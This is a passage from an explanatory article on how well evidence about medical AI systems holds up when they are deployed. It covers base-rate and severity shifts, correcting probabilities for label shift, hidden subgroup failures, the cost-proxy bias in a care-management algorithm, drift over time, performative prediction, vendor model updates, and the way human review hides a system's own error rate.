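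The 61% sensitivity reflects one hospital's mix of large and small air pockets. The same software would have a sensitivity of about 87% if four in five were large, and about 50% if only one in ten were. The researchers may have changed the mix by leaving out 22 affected sides because doctors had inserted a chest tube between the two scans, which doctors tend to do for larger air pockets. Many small ones need only observation, so a low sensitivity for them is less alarming, but a hospital that wanted the software to clear images by itself would need separate sensitivity figures for large and small pockets.

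Specificity similarly depends on the mix of patients without the condition. Ten of the software's 19 false alarms came from folds of skin, and four from emphysema, a lung disease that can leave large air spaces. A hospital with many emphysema patients would probably see more false alarms.

In practice, the base rate and the severity of cases often change together. When a test moves from a specialist clinic to general screening, the condition becomes rarer and the remaining cases tend to be milder, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. This offsets some of the effect in the table. Suppose that as the base rate fell from 10% to 1%, sensitivity also fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and specificity rose to 0.97. There would then be about 3 misses per 1,000 cleared cases, compared with 1.1 in the table, and 19% of flags would be right, compared with 15% in the table.

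It is less clear how often this happens. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues looked for the pattern in 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (2013). According to Usher-Smith and colleagues' summary, one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose, which makes a large difference between a screening programme and a specialist ward, where the disease is more common.

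### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

When only the base rate has changed, an organisation can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the method. Write P for probabilities in the old conditions and P′ for those in the new ones. Bayes' rule holds in both, and P(*x*|*y*) is the same in both by assumption. Setting the two versions equal gives

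P′(*y*|*x*) = k · P(*y*|*x*) · P′(*y*) / P(*y*)

where k is whatever number makes the probabilities for a given *x* add up to 1. With a yes-or-no condition it is easier to work in odds, meaning the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a model was built where 10% of patients were ill and is used where 1% are. The odds of illness in the population fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the correction divides every patient's odds by 11. If the model gives a patient an 80% probability of illness, the odds are 4. The corrected odds are 4/11, which is a probability of about 27%.

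The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same, but it does change which patients fall below a fixed level of risk. If a hospital lets the model clear anyone whose risk is under 2%, then after this fall in the base rate it could clear everyone whose uncorrected score is under 18%. If the base rate had risen from 10% to 20%, a patient with an uncorrected score of 2% would have a real risk of 4.4%, and a hospital using uncorrected scores would be clearing people it had meant to keep for review.

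*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 medical image classification tasks. Its experiments showed that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance.

### Estimating the new rate without labels

The correction requires the new base rate, which a hospital may not know. Counting the flags gives the wrong answer. In the table's 1% column the system flags 585 of 10,000 cases, or 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. But if s and c are known from validation, the share of cases that the system flags, q, must equal sπ′ + (1 − c)(1 − π′). Solving for π′ gives

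π′ = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

Here that is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, the correct base rate, and nobody has had to diagnose a single new patient.

The same approach works for any number of categories, with one equation for each, and Saerens and colleagues already described it as the standard procedure. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved that its estimates approach the true rates as the number of cases grows, and showed how quickly the error shrinks. Epidemiologists had published a version of it in 1966. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its outputs distinguish the categories to some extent. Every category that occurs in use must also appear in the training data, so the method can't count cases of a new disease.

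Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs. The method starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects each new patient's probability using that estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general statistical technique for estimating unknown quantities.

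They tried both methods on artificial data, with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true rate in the test set was 10%, the EM method estimated 14.7% on average and the flag-counting formula 18.1%. Both were too high, even though P(*x*|*y*) was unchanged by design. The formula's estimate was probably too high because the team measured the network's error rates on its own training cases, which would make the network look more accurate than it was. The corrections still improved classification. With the EM estimate, the share of correct classifications rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given. An estimate that is nearly 50% too high can therefore improve classification and still be a poor basis for calculating how many patients a system will miss.

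The EM method depends on good calibration, and *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) found that several estimation methods became less accurate as calibration got worse. A newer method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) beat EM on two standard sets of small images, but it also assumes that P(*x*|*y*) stays fixed.

### When the assumption fails

That assumption rules out the spectrum effect and a new scanner that makes the same disease look different. Small departures from it matter most when the condition is rare. If the specificity in the 1% example were really 0.945 instead of 0.95, the formula would give a base rate of 1.6%, more than 50% above the true figure.

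Larger departures can lead a hospital to the wrong decision. Suppose the system in the table has been working at a base rate of 10%, flagging 13.5% of patients, and the share flagged rises to 22%. The formula would give a new base rate of 20%, at which 82% of the flags are right. But a new scanner that lowered the specificity to about 86% would produce the same 22% with no increase in illness, and only 41% of the flags would be right. A hospital that trusted the formula might let the system act on its flags when most of them were wrong.

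The right method also depends on the kind of shift. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that under covariate shift the average of a well-calibrated model's probabilities accurately estimates the base rate. If the extra flags came from more older patients arriving, and the model gets their individual risks right, correcting those risks would make them wrong.

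One way to relax the assumption is to divide each class into subclasses, such as large and small air pockets, and estimate how common each has become. This allows for a change in severity, and *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* does it from unlabelled data. The method still assumes that each subclass looks the same as before, so it would not help with the new scanner. Doctors would need to check some of the flagged patients to find out whether illness or the scanner had caused the extra flags. A random sample of a few dozen would usually be enough to tell, because 82% of the flags would be right in one case and 41% in the other.

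## Which groups can an average accuracy figure hide?

The overall sensitivity of the pneumothorax software in Tokyo averaged its good results on large air pockets with its poor results on small ones. Every overall error rate is an average of this kind. If a group *g* makes up a share w(*g*) of the cases, and the system errs on a share e(*g*) of that group, the overall rate is

r = Σ w(*g*) · e(*g*)

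Suppose a system errs on 20% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of a validation study, and on 1% of all other cases. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, or about 2%. If an organisation then uses the system where the same group makes up 30% of cases, the overall rate rises to 6.7%, even though the error rate within each group has not changed. The rise results from both the shift in population and the system's weakness with that group. The overall figures hide this weakness, but splitting the original results by group would have revealed it before the move.

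The formula also gives the worst case, in which all the system's mistakes fall on one group. With an overall error rate of 2%, a group that makes up 5% of cases would then have an error rate of 40%. If the group made up 2% of cases, the system would be wrong about it every time.

### Rare and subtle cases

Training usually minimises the average error over the training cases, so a group with few cases has little influence on the result. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for this effect in a network that detected hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network caught 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0%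 of subtle fractures.

Scarcity may explain the cervical result. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the fractures, while the most common type made up half, and the network detected 99.7% of that type. But it also detected 95.7% of a type that made up only 5%. The researchers trained another network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to fingers. It did best on images with metal hardware such as screws, which are uncommon but easy to see. A few examples can apparently be enough to train a network if the sign is obvious.

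### Subtypes that nobody labelled

The hospital's original labels recorded only whether there was a fracture, so nobody could have reported the result for subtle fractures until the radiologist sorted them. Oakden-Rayner's team call this problem hidden stratification. In their most worrying example, a network was trained to find pneumothorax in public chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

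The network had probably learned to look for the drain as a shortcut. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital that let this network clear images unattended because of its overall AUROC would be relying on it most for patients without a drain, the group in which it performed worst.

The radiologist found the pattern by reading through errors, which takes time and depends on what the reader notices. Experts could instead list and label every important subtype in advance, but they may leave some out. A third method is to have an algorithm group similar images and then look for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On the arm X-rays, the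 method separated almost nothing.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied a newer version of the algorithm to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 test images from a public chest X-ray dataset. When they split the results by recorded attributes such as sex, race and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Across the 15 groups the algorithm found, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. The lowest figure comes from a group of images the model almost always called positive. Some of that gap results from how the algorithm forms the groups, because it uses the model's own predictions.

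Another group consists largely of images with tubes and other support devices. The model's accuracy there was 0.91, better than its overall 0.87, but its sensitivity was only 0.15, so it missed about 85% of the enlarged hearts. The accuracy was still high because few patients in the group had an enlarged heart.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that grouping images by a network's internal features may not reveal irrelevant differences between them, such as how a technician took them, because training tends to make the network ignore those differences. Bissoto's team nevertheless found that the angle of the X-ray and other technical factors matched their groups better than patients' demographics did, perhaps because they also used features from a second, non-medical network. Some of their groups did not match any recorded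 factor.

### A stand-in for the right answer

A system can also fail a group because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. They examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score in the top 3% automatically identified a patient for this help. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

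The algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of a Black patient's costs therefore understated the patient's needs. A validation study that also used costs as the right answer would have missed this problem, even if it compared the two groups.

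To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients near the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

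### Ill patients labelled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often X-ray classifiers label an ill patient as healthy, the error that matters most if software clears images by itself. They used three public collections totaling 707,626 images. In the Boston collection, the error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common for patients in two of these groups. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the differences, because women accounted for 48% of the images.

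The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the classifiers were biased towards calling them healthy, not just less accurate for them. The labels may have the same bias, because software extracted them from medical records and doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups.

The disparity tended to reverse when the researchers calculated the share of patients labelled healthy who were actually ill. By that measure, the classifiers did better for women than for men, and better for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer young patients are ill. A hospital that tracked only this measure could conclude that the software was safest for people under 20, even though it was especially likely to miss their illnesses.

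More recent models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group contained more than 25,000 cases, so chance can't account for the difference.

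### Does a fair model stay fair at a new site?

Developers can reduce such gaps, for example by giving small groups more weight in training, or by penalising a network for storing information about a patient's age, sex or race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether the improvement holds on images from other collections. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering four diagnoses, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, and ran them on five other collections.

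In Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed with ordinary training differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Several methods closed this gap with little loss in AUROC, but models with smaller gaps in error rates often had larger gaps in calibration.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate at the other sites too, but their fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One model, trained on the Stanford images, wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, creating a gap of about three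 points. A hospital therefore can't trust the formula's answer if it combines its own mix of patients with each group's error rate from a study elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing the models that stored the least demographic information. At new sites, those models had smaller gaps between groups, on average, than the models that had the smallest gaps on data from their original sites.

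### Small groups and false alarms

A hospital that wants to check accuracy by patient group will often have very few cases in some groups. In their prospective study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparity beyond what different sepsis rates would explain. But the 103,818 encounters at the Ohio site included only 30 sepsis cases in Asian patients and seven in patients whose race the researchers classed as "other".

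We can conclude little from such numbers, as the 95% confidence intervals below show. They are calculated with a standard formula (Wilson's), and the last row assumes that the model caught four of the seven.

| Group | True cases | Share caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hip fractures | 643 | 98.1% | 97% to 99% |
| Cervical fractures | 81 | 91.1% | 83% to 96% |
| Subtle fractures | 38 | 90.0% | 77% to 96% |
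| Rarest location (subtrochanteric) | 29 | 95.7% | 82% to 99% |
| Sepsis in "other" race group, Ohio | 7 | 57% (supposed) | 25% to 84% |

The network is very probably worse at subtle fractures than at fractures in general, but it might miss anywhere from one in 25 of them to nearly one in four. For the rarest location, the data can't show whether the network is better or worse than average. Halving the width of these intervals takes about four times as many cases.

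Testing many groups brings the opposite risk, of finding differences that aren't there. At the usual 5% significance level, a hospital that tests 20 groups will get one false alarm on average if the system works equally well for all of them. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold for each test falls to 0.25%, which makes a real weakness in a small group harder to detect.

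In Bissoto's study, accuracy differed significantly from the rest in 8 of 17 recorded groups. Chance alone would produce about one such difference at the 5% level, so most of the eight are probably real. A hospital could find out which by testing the system on new cases from the same groups, because a difference that arose by chance would seldom appear again.

### Granting authority only where the evidence is good

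If the evidence is good for only some groups, a hospital can limit the system's authority to those groups. For example, software might clear chest X-rays unattended for adults under 80, while radiologists read everyone else's. Regulators do something similar when they authorise a device for a stated population. In the example at the start, sending the weak group to human reviewers would cut the error rate of the unattended decisions from 2% to 1%. The rate would stay at 1% even if the group grew to 30% of cases, because the extra cases would add to the reviewers' workload, not to the system's errors.

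*One Size Fits None* (2025) recommends the milder measure of publishing results for each group, so that clinicians know when to question or override a model. This helps only if a clinician sees the case before the decision takes effect.

A hospital can set limits for a group only if it can tell who belongs to that group before the system acts. It can't set aside every pneumothorax without a drain, because finding them is the software's job, and reserving every image without a drain for radiologists would leave the software with little to do. The hospital also can't set limits for groups whose results it has never examined. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices authorised in the US, of which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

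The number of groups also grows quickly when categories are combined. In the Boston collection, the categories for sex, age, race and insurance make 180 combinations, many of them nearly empty. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to setting a separate threshold for each group for this reason, and add that self-reported race has no clear boundaries. Both objections apply equally to giving a system a separate level of authority for each group.

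Leaving some patients out can also be unfair, because they would often be the ones researchers have studied least. According to a summary in Zach Evans's newsletter, Chen, Li and Lin reviewed 171 studies of medical AI models already approved or in use, and none involved a low-income country. If software reports some patients' X-rays within minutes while others wait weeks for a radiologist, the hospital adds unequal waiting times to the existing inequality in research.

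One reply is that the patients left out may also wait less than before, because radiologists have fewer images to read. That depends on whether the hospital uses the time saved to shorten the queue or to cut staff. A second reply is that the restriction can be temporary. If the software also runs on the images that radiologists read, without affecting care, the hospital can compare its results with theirs and gather the missing evidence. The hospital will learn more about the software's accuracy on these patients than on the others, because nobody reads the images the software clears.

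For very small groups, however, "temporary" could mean a long time. The Ohio site recorded its seven sepsis cases in just over a year, so it would need about 15 years to reach 100. Pooling cases from several hospitals would be faster, but Yang's results suggest that the pooled figures may not hold at each one. The hospital could also refuse to let the system act alone for anyone until there is enough evidence for every group. That would treat the groups equally, but everybody would have to wait for the smallest.

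Human review may not be the safer option for some groups, though all these replies assume it is. Doctors had the final say over many of the patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, and 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme were Black. Picking patients at random with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Before a hospital reserves a group for human review, it should compare the reviewers' errors in that group with the system's, because keeping the system away from those patients will not protect them if the reviewers miss more.

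## Why does a system get worse over time when nobody has changed it?

Even a hospital that has tested a system on its own patients, group by group, knows only how it performed during the test. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the first Epic sepsis model because nurses said they were getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Nobody had altered the model, but many feverish patients now had a virus. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

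*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients, so the share would have risen even with a perfect model. But the total number of alerts also rose, by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The team did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false.

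### Sudden, seasonal and gradual drift

Finlayson's team sort the causes of drift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Most of the cases in this table come from their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*.

| Category | What changed | Effect | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A hospital replaced its data software | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care lost accuracy, because the new software recorded the same measurements differently | Sudden |
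| Technology | US insurers and hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes | One in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% | Sudden |
| Population and setting | More people took statins, which lower cholesterol | A model's predicted risks of heart disease stopped matching the real ones | Gradual |
| Population and setting | Flu spreads in winter | The base rate rises and falls | Seasonal |
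| Behaviour | Medicare brought in new sepsis codes and payment categories | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold | Sudden |
| Behaviour | Some doctors mark the skin around a mole with a pen | The specificity of a melanoma detector changed by up to 40% | With each new group of users |

A sudden change can make even a recent validation result out of date within a day. A new scanner can have this effect if the model relies on a shortcut, such as which scanner took the image, rather than on signs of disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from similar patients, taken under similar hospital conditions such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A hospital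 can repeat the validation before it switches to a new scanner or changes its software, because it plans those changes, but it gets no such notice of an epidemic.

Seasonal drift is more predictable. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use flu as an example of a base-rate shift. A hospital that tests a pneumonia tool from May to September learns little about how it will perform in January. The chest X-ray trial by Storey and colleagues ran for twelve months, so it covered each season once, but one winter can differ a lot from the next. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the US, relied too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern. It missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow that pattern, and later overestimated flu by a wide margin.

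### Calibration usually fails before ranking

Gradual drift shows up most clearly over a decade or so. EuroSCORE, for example, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how its predictions compared with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
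| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted risk divided by actual risk | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which probably raised the predictions. Fewer died, most likely because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 but did not steadily decline, since better care can lower everyone's risk without changing which patients are in most danger.

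A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed nothing. But if the overestimate was proportional for all patients, a predicted risk of 10% in 2011 meant a real risk of about 4%. A system allowed to act on every patient with a predicted risk above 10% would have acted on many people whose real risk was much lower. The ratio of predicted to actual risk roughly doubled in ten years, which is an increase of about 7% a year. At that pace, a well-calibrated model will overestimate risk by a quarter after about three years, so a hospital that can't tolerate a larger error needs to repeat the validation by then.

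Researchers built models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), the original study, recommends updating models when drift is rapid, not only on a fixed schedule of every year or two.

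Some kinds of model may last longer than others, but the evidence conflicts. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days. Calibration got worse for all seven, though less for neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) than for most regressions. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the tree-based models made overly extreme predictions.

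Accuracy measures other than calibration can decline too. Guan and colleagues report that the four models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals remained effective for more than a year and then slowly got worse. Ten-fold cross-validation had been a poor guide to how long they would last. It mixes cases from the whole period, so it doesn't test a model trained on earlier cases against only later ones. Guan and colleagues also cite strong evidence that five models of heart-surgery risk in the UK got worse between 2012 and 2019.

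### Systems that held up

Other systems have stayed accurate for years, even through the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. The AUROCs did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. One of the kidney models had an AUROC of 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

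Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the team found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones at a given threshold. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, the vendor. Only about 1% to 2% of patients had sepsis or delirium, so the study could have missed a modest decline in those models. One plausible reason for the stability is that the developers had removed inputs that mostly reflect what staff already suspect, such as tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. Those inputs depend on staff habits, which can change quickly.

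A model that relies on physiology may stay reliable longer than one that relies on hospital routine. *Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia* describes a model that detects abnormal potassium levels from the heart's electrical signal. The model performed about as well after the pandemic began as before, except for severe potassium deficiency at one hospital, which had only six such cases from before the pandemic.

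A change that should cause trouble may turn out to be harmless, but a new laboratory test could make an unchanged model less reliable. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Older tests were positive almost exclusively in patients having a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity tests can detect troponin in most healthy people. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* adds that levels are often raised in older patients and those with kidney problems. Switching to the newer tests would be a concept shift, and a model that treats any detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack would start raising false alarms that day.

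*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect at two Toronto hospitals that had made the switch and found none. The model predicted death within two weeks from 91 inputs, so a change in one of them probably made little difference. But at another hospital, the researchers detected shifts when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. With those shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12, so a model that still works after one change may fail after another.

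### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A system can also appear to get worse because it works. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor treats the patient in time, and the patient recovers. The hospital's records now contain a warning with no deterioration after it, just as they would after a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* likewise cautions that using T-MACS, a model that helps diagnose heart problems, can make it less accurate by changing both the mix of cases and the link between its inputs and patients' outcomes.

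Retraining on such records can make matters worse. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a warning sign such as an abnormal blood test. Without early treatment, 40 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900 deteriorate. A model trained on these patients assigns a risk of 40% to those with the sign and 2% to the rest, and raises an alert for any risk above 20%. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations among them. The developers then retrain the model on the new records.

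| Per 1,000 patients | Before the model | First model in use | Retrained model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for patients with the sign | none | 40% | 10% |
| Patients flagged and treated early | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deteriorations among patients with the sign | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Deteriorations among the rest | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total deteriorations | 58 | 28 | 58 |

While the first model is in use, 40 of the 100 patients it flags would deteriorate without treatment, but treatment prevents 30 of those deteriorations. Only 10 alerts are followed by a deterioration, so the measured positive predictive value is 10%, and 30 of the 90 apparent false alarms are alerts that led to successful treatment. Measured sensitivity also falls, from 69% (40 of 58) to 36% (10 of 28), even though the model gives each patient the same score as before. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch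 off a model that was helping to prevent about half of all deteriorations.

The retrained model predicts a risk of only 10% for patients with the sign, because those in its training records were treated. That is below the threshold, so the alerts and early treatment stop, and the 30 extra deteriorations return. If the developers retrain again on these newest records, the predicted risk goes back to 40% and the cycle repeats. Doctors would recognise some of these patients without an alert, which would limit the harm. The full harm would occur if the system ordered treatment unattended and staff had stopped looking for the sign themselves. Adding treatment status to the training data does not solve the problem. Every flagged patient was treated, so the new records contain no untreated patients with the sign to learn from.

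Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general case in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. That change can also make the prediction come true. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because a model predicts default, the higher payments make default more likely, and the model looks accurate.

To state this mathematically, let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when the organisation uses that model. If ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, the average error in use is

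PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. Ordinary training ignores their effect on the cases and treats the distribution as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data.

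The hospital in the example doesn't meet that condition, because the data change abruptly when the predicted risk crosses 20%. It has no stable model. If the model predicts a risk above 20% for patients with the sign, staff treat them early and their true risk is 10%. If it predicts less, nobody treats them early and their true risk is 40%. Validation on records from before the launch covers patients whose care the model had not yet influenced, so the results can become out of date as soon as staff start acting on its predictions.

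### When the supplier changes the product

Sometimes the model itself has changed and the hospital does not know. Many organisations use large language models that run on a supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model without renaming the product. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions from a radiology training exam twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of the difference could be random, since language models can answer the same question differently on the same day, and a changed answer may be an improvement. But a change in patients or medical practice cannot explain the difference, because the questions were the same both times.

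An update can also disrupt a task without making the model less capable. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. An automated process that ran the code directly would have failed because of these marks, though a person would have deleted them.

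A hospital can distinguish a supplier's change from drift in the world by running a stored set of cases through the product again. If the outputs differ more than two runs of the same version would, the supplier has probably changed something. If they match but accuracy on new patients has fallen, the cause is in the patients, the data or the way staff work. A validation result applies only to the version the hospital tested, so the hospital can rely on it over time only if its contract fixes the version or requires notice of every change.

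## Does evidence gathered under human review still hold once the review stops?

When a hospital removes the person who checked each decision, it no longer uses the arrangement it tested, even if a contract fixes the model's version. Many studies measure a doctor or a judge who uses a system, so their error rates describe the person and the system together. Unattended use depends on the error rate of the system alone, which such a study may not have measured.

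### The pair and the system

Let *e* be the system's own error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *v* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For yes-or-no decisions, the pair's error rate is

r(pair) = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*v*

The first term counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second those that the reviewer adds. Here are four reviewers of the same system, which gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong:

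| Reviewer | System's errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Pair's error rate | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1.9% | 90.1% |
| Hurried | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 4.9% | 93.1% |
| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10.0% | 100% |
| Distrustful | 60 of 100 | 108 of 900 | 14.8% | 83.2% |

If a hospital measured a 1.9% error rate with the attentive reviewer and then removed the review, errors would rise about fivefold, while removing the distrustful reviewer would cut errors by a third. The hospital can't predict which will happen from the combined error rate of system and reviewer alone. Even if reviewers never overturn a correct output, a combined error rate of 1% could come from a system that errs on 1% of cases and a reviewer who catches nothing, or from a system that errs on 10% and a reviewer who catches nine errors in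 ten.

Studies have found that a system can do better or worse alone than under human review. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a randomised trial of 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to require cash bail and, in a random half of cases, also saw a recommendation calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Used alone, the formula would have tended to do worse than the judge, because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released. The judge's error rate with the formula would therefore have understated the formula's error rate when used alone.

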